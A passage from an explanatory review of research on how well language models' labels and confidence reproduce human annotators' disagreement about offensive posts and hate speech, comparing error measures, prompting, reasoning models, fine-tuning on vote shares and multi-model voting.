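The squared errors are better evidence. If the 3–2 tweets all divided the population 60/40, a model whose answers matched those shares for each tweet would have an error of about 0.02. If they divided it 80/20, the error would be about 0.06. GPT-4o's error of 0.19 is much closer to the 0.24 of a model that never varies its answer, so GPT-4o was too certain to match the votes, although its answers did vary a little.

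A low error on the 3–2 tweets wouldn't show that a model recognises disagreement, because a program that answered 0.5 for every tweet would score 0.01 on them. Over the whole dataset that program would score 0.135, better than every model tested except GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). A program that always answered 0.34, the average share of "offensive" votes, would score better than every model tested. Squared error penalises confident mistakes so heavily that a model with real knowledge of offensive language can score worse than a program that gives the same answer every time.

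Lu and colleagues also report that the rank correlation between GPT-4o's answers and the votes fell from 0.81 on unanimous tweets to 0.23 on 3–2 tweets. Much of this fall comes from the range of the soft labels. Unanimous tweets have a soft label of 0 or 1, while 3–2 tweets have 0.4 or 0.6, so within that group the correlation measures only how well the model predicts which side won by one vote. If the population split 60/40 on each of those tweets, with half the tweets leaning each way, a model that always gave the more popular answer would have a correlation of 0.2.

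Sampling one answer at each of five temperatures also makes the models look more certain than they are. At temperature 0 a model always gives its most probable answer, and other low temperatures also make that answer more likely. Suppose the probability of "offensive" is 0.6 at temperature 1. It rises to 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.84 at 0.25. The expected share of "offensive" answers across the five samples is then 0.75. All five answers would be the same 22% of the time, compared with 9% if they were all sampled at temperature 1.

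The prompt also matters, because the models were asked whether each tweet fitted a definition of offensive language that included profanity and vulgar expressions, not how people would vote. A model that outputs "yes" five times for a tweet containing "crap" may be applying that definition correctly. This could help explain why the models were right about only 46% of the tweets that annotators had narrowly voted "not offensive".

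Adding examples to the prompt improved accuracy more than confidence. With examples from all three levels of agreement, GPT-4o's accuracy on the test tweets rose from 80% to 84%, but its squared error on 3–2 tweets rose slightly, from 0.19 to 0.20. Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B (April 2024), training it further on labelled tweets. Training on 3–2 tweets alone cut its error on such tweets from 0.23 to 0.17, but its error on unanimous tweets was 0.10, compared with 0.04 after training on all three levels. The near-random labels of the 3–2 tweets probably made the model less certain about all tweets.

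### Later tests of probabilities and repeated answers

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) measured model uncertainty from token probabilities instead of repeated answers. They tested two Qwen2.5 models (September 2024), Llama 3.2 1B (September 2024) and Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) on four datasets of hateful, offensive, violent or unacceptable posts. They report that every model's uncertainty rose as annotators disagreed more.

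This result may be partly built into the measure, which scores how poorly a model's output matches each annotator's label. Suppose the score is one minus the probability of that label, and a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.9 on every post. If all five annotators say "offensive", the average score is 0.1. If two of them say "not offensive", the average rises to 0.42, although the model is just as certain. The entropy of the model's probabilities would be a cleaner test.

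Lai and colleagues also looked at cases where a model chose a label that no annotator had chosen. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave these labels higher confidence than those with 1 or 1.5 billion. A platform that reviewed only low-confidence posts could therefore miss more of these cases with the larger models. But the datasets used scales of four or five answers, and three of them had fewer than six annotators per post on average, so a larger panel might have included someone who chose some of these labels.

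The most direct comparison for newer models concerns emotions, not hate speech. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B (April 2025) on 2,000 Reddit comments. They collected 40 answers per comment from each model and compared the entropy of the answers with that of the annotators' votes. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24. A much smaller RoBERTa classifier trained on the same dataset reached 0.47, although it may have seen some of these comments in training.

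Inoshita and colleagues also reported the correlation at each temperature. For GPT-5.4 mini it was about 0.21 at both temperature 0 and temperature 1, while for Qwen3 8B it rose from 0.11 to 0.21. A low temperature can therefore hide some of a model's uncertainty, but raising the temperature didn't make any of these models good at finding contested comments.

### Asking a model to predict the vote

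In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) told models that annotators might disagree and compared two ways of getting a prediction. The first was to ask for the percentage of annotators who would choose a label. The second was to ask ten times for the most likely human label and count the answers. They used the Gab posts described earlier and data on emotions and on the helpfulness of chatbot answers.

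In 95% of 120 comparisons, the stated percentages tracked annotator disagreement more closely than the counts did. The counts were usually better at predicting the majority label. This is partly because the two prompts asked different questions. If 60% of annotators would call a post hateful, a model asked for the most likely label should answer "hateful" all ten times, so a count of ten out of ten doesn't show that the model has missed the disagreement.

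Ni and colleagues' main conclusion is that the training used to produce reasoning models makes them worse at predicting annotator disagreement. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) and four smaller models from the same series with ordinary chat models built on the same underlying models.

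The hate speech results are more mixed. The table shows averages over five model sizes, with no example posts in the prompt. It also includes DeBERTa, a small classifier trained on annotators' vote shares. Variance here is p(1 − p), where p is the share of "hateful" votes, so it is highest for an even split. The gap is the average difference between the predicted and actual shares.

| | Correlation with annotators' variance, random posts | Gap, random posts | Gap, contested posts |
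|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, answers at once | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Chat model, told to reason first | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning model | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| DeBERTa, trained on votes | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

On random Gab posts, the reasoning models did slightly better than the chat models. On contested posts, they did slightly worse than chat models that reasoned before answering, but better than chat models that answered immediately. The evidence against reasoning models comes mainly from the combined results for all five sets of labels, where they did better in only 18% of the comparisons on contested texts.

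Most of the reasoning models in the study also never went through this kind of training. DeepSeek made the smaller ones by training existing models to imitate text that R1 generated. The study therefore shows more about R1's style of reasoning than about reinforcement learning.

Ni and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference. They read a sample of 40 texts on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), made different predictions. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took into account people with different backgrounds. Forcing the reasoning models to think for longer rarely helped.

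None of the methods did well on the contested posts. The researchers chose posts where the minority's share was between a third and a half, so a program that always answered 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points. Every average error in the last column is larger. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since some of these posts had close votes only by chance.

DeBERTa estimated vote shares best on random posts and worst on contested ones. A moderation team would probably care more about accuracy on random posts, because it doesn't know in advance which posts people will dispute. DeBERTa also had the highest correlation with annotators' variance, so training on thousands of real votes helped more than using a larger model.

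### Training a language model on the votes

Developers can train a language model on annotators' votes too. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a label, a short explanation and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. The explanation has to justify the label and mention anything in the text that might divide readers. GPT-4o was given the annotators' votes and wrote the explanations used for training.

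In the first phase, the model learns to imitate these answers. The weights of the label and the explanation depend on how much the annotators agreed, while the confidence always has a weight of 1. The label has a weight of 0.6 on a unanimous tweet and 0.2 on a 3–2 tweet, so the model learns labels mainly from clear cases. The explanation's weight rises from 0.01 on a unanimous tweet to 0.05 on a 3–2 tweet, so the model learns reasons for disagreement mainly from contested cases.

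In the second phase, the model writes several answers to each tweet, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Half of the maximum reward depends on the explanation, which another language model grades. The other half is one minus the gap between the model's probabilities and the votes. For a tweet that three of five annotators called offensive, this part works as follows:

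| Model's answer | Implied probability of "offensive" | Gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Not offensive, 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Offensive, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Not offensive, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A hesitant answer that sides with the minority of annotators scores higher than a very confident answer that sides with the majority, because it is closer to how the annotators' votes were split.

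Lu and colleagues tested the method on MD-Agreement, among other datasets. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Training | Accuracy | Average gap | Correlation with vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.269 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on majority labels | 82% | 0.196 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning with explanations and confidence | 80% | 0.173 | 0.67 |
| The same, then rewards for correct labels | 82% | 0.168 | 0.71 |
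| Two-phase method | 84% | 0.160 | 0.75 |

The two-phase method is best on every measure, but ordinary fine-tuning is a weak comparison because it never shows the model how the annotators voted. Teaching the model to give an explanation and state its confidence accounts for nearly two-thirds of the reduction in the gap from 0.196 to 0.160. The two-phase method's gap is only 0.008 smaller than that of the strongest alternative in the table. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern, with gaps of 0.240 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.182 for the strongest alternative and 0.169 for the two-phase method.

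A gap of 0.160 may also be closer to the lowest achievable gap than it looks. Because each tweet has only five votes, even a model that predicted the population's split exactly would have an average gap of about 0.17 on tweets that divide people 60/40, 0.13 on 80/20 tweets and 0.08 on 95/5 tweets. A program that gave every test tweet a 20% chance of being offensive would have a gap of 0.29. Untrained Qwen3 was only slightly better than that, and untrained Llama 3.1, at 0.316, was worse.

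The correlation of 0.75 is between the model's probability of "offensive" and the share of "offensive" votes. A model can raise it just by telling offensive tweets from harmless ones, so a high value doesn't mean that the model is good at finding contested tweets. Correlating the model's entropy with the annotators' entropy would be more informative.

The skill seems to transfer only weakly between tasks. Training Qwen3 on emotions with the two-phase method reduced its gap on MD-Agreement to 0.244, from 0.269 without training. Training on sarcasm reduced the gap to 0.228 but lowered the correlation from 0.58 to 0.53. A platform would therefore probably need to train its model on annotator votes about its own kind of content.

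### Changing the question

Repeating one prompt shows only how stable a model's answer is for that prompt. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the answer depends on the prompt. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-4o mini (July 2024) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026), the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment on screen layouts. The models labelled each tweet for offensive language and hate speech under 12 designs. The designs varied whether the model answered both questions together and in which order, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times per design.

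When the design stayed the same, the median kappa between runs was 0.91. Between designs it was 0.76, and between the models and the human majority it was 0.54. All the answers came from temperature 1, where most models still give the same answer when they get the same question again. Low temperatures are therefore unlikely to be the main reason models look so certain in other studies.

The proportion of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. Part of this range comes from differences between models, since GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech on average and GPT-4o mini labelled 39.8%. The design also affected the models more than the layout had affected people. The models' share of hate speech labels had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points between designs that didn't ask for confidence, compared with 2.7 for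 human annotators between Kern and colleagues' five layouts. This comparison is rough because the designs weren't the same as the layouts.

Reiter and colleagues then checked what the stated confidence predicted:

| Confidence compared with agreement with | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| The same model under another design | 0.05–0.06 |
| The same model in another run of the same design | 0.07–0.10 |
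| The human majority | 0.16 for offensive language, 0.11 for hate speech |
| One human annotator | 0.22 for offensive language, 0.16 for hate speech |

Stated confidence therefore predicted the model's next answer much better than it predicted a person's answer. The prompt may partly explain this, because it didn't define what the score from 0% to 100% should measure. If the score was meant to be the probability that a yes-or-no label is correct, it shouldn't fall below 50%, because the other label would then be more likely.

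Asking for confidence also changed the answers, raising the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowering the share labelled hate speech by 1.0. Showing the same tweets six at a time lowered the average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points. A platform that sends posts below 80% confidence to moderators could therefore change the moderators' workload by grouping posts to save money.

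Varying the design might identify contested posts better than repeating one prompt, but Reiter and colleagues' main results don't show whether the tweets whose labels changed were the ones people disagreed about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) offers some evidence of this link in political texts. It found that for most models, small changes to the prompt altered the label significantly more often on texts that people disagreed about.

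### Disagreement between models

Another option is to ask several models and treat their answers as votes. Nakamura and colleagues did this with 13 models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and each of the three researchers labelled every text using the same instructions as the models.

They measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that gave a particular label. It is 0 when all 13 agree, 0.14 for a 12–1 vote and 0.26 for an 11–2 vote. In the seven studies where the people agreed most, the average was 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed and 0.250 on texts where they were split. In the other seven studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. The models disagreed about three times as much on the texts that divided people.

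This is encouraging, but the task differs from hate speech annotation. The three people were doctoral students applying a written codebook, so many of their disagreements probably came from gaps in the codebook rather than differences in values. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one of the studies, agreement among the three rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more. Clearer rules wouldn't settle a dispute between people who apply the same rule but find different things offensive.

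The evidence for the same pattern in offensive language is weaker. In the 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, the kappa between different models was generally above 0.6 on tweets where annotators were unanimous. On tweets where annotators split 3–2, many pairs of models fell below 0.4, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) had a kappa of only 0.28. The kappa between repeated answers from the same model stayed above 0.75 on these 3–2 tweets. Comparing different models therefore revealed much more disagreement than questioning one model repeatedly.

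Different thresholds could explain why this works. Suppose all the models rank posts in roughly the same order but set different thresholds, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o mini seem to do for hate speech. They will agree about posts at either end of the ranking and disagree about those in the middle, where people with different thresholds also disagree.

The models' vote shares still can't replace a soft label. They depend on which models the researchers include, and no set of models is a sample of the public. Models may also disagree less than people. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items in a dataset about AI safety, and it cites earlier work in which people disagreed more than models on such tasks. This is a particular risk with implicit hate. If none of the models detects a coded phrase,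 they will all label the post harmless, even if human readers disagree because only some of them know the code.
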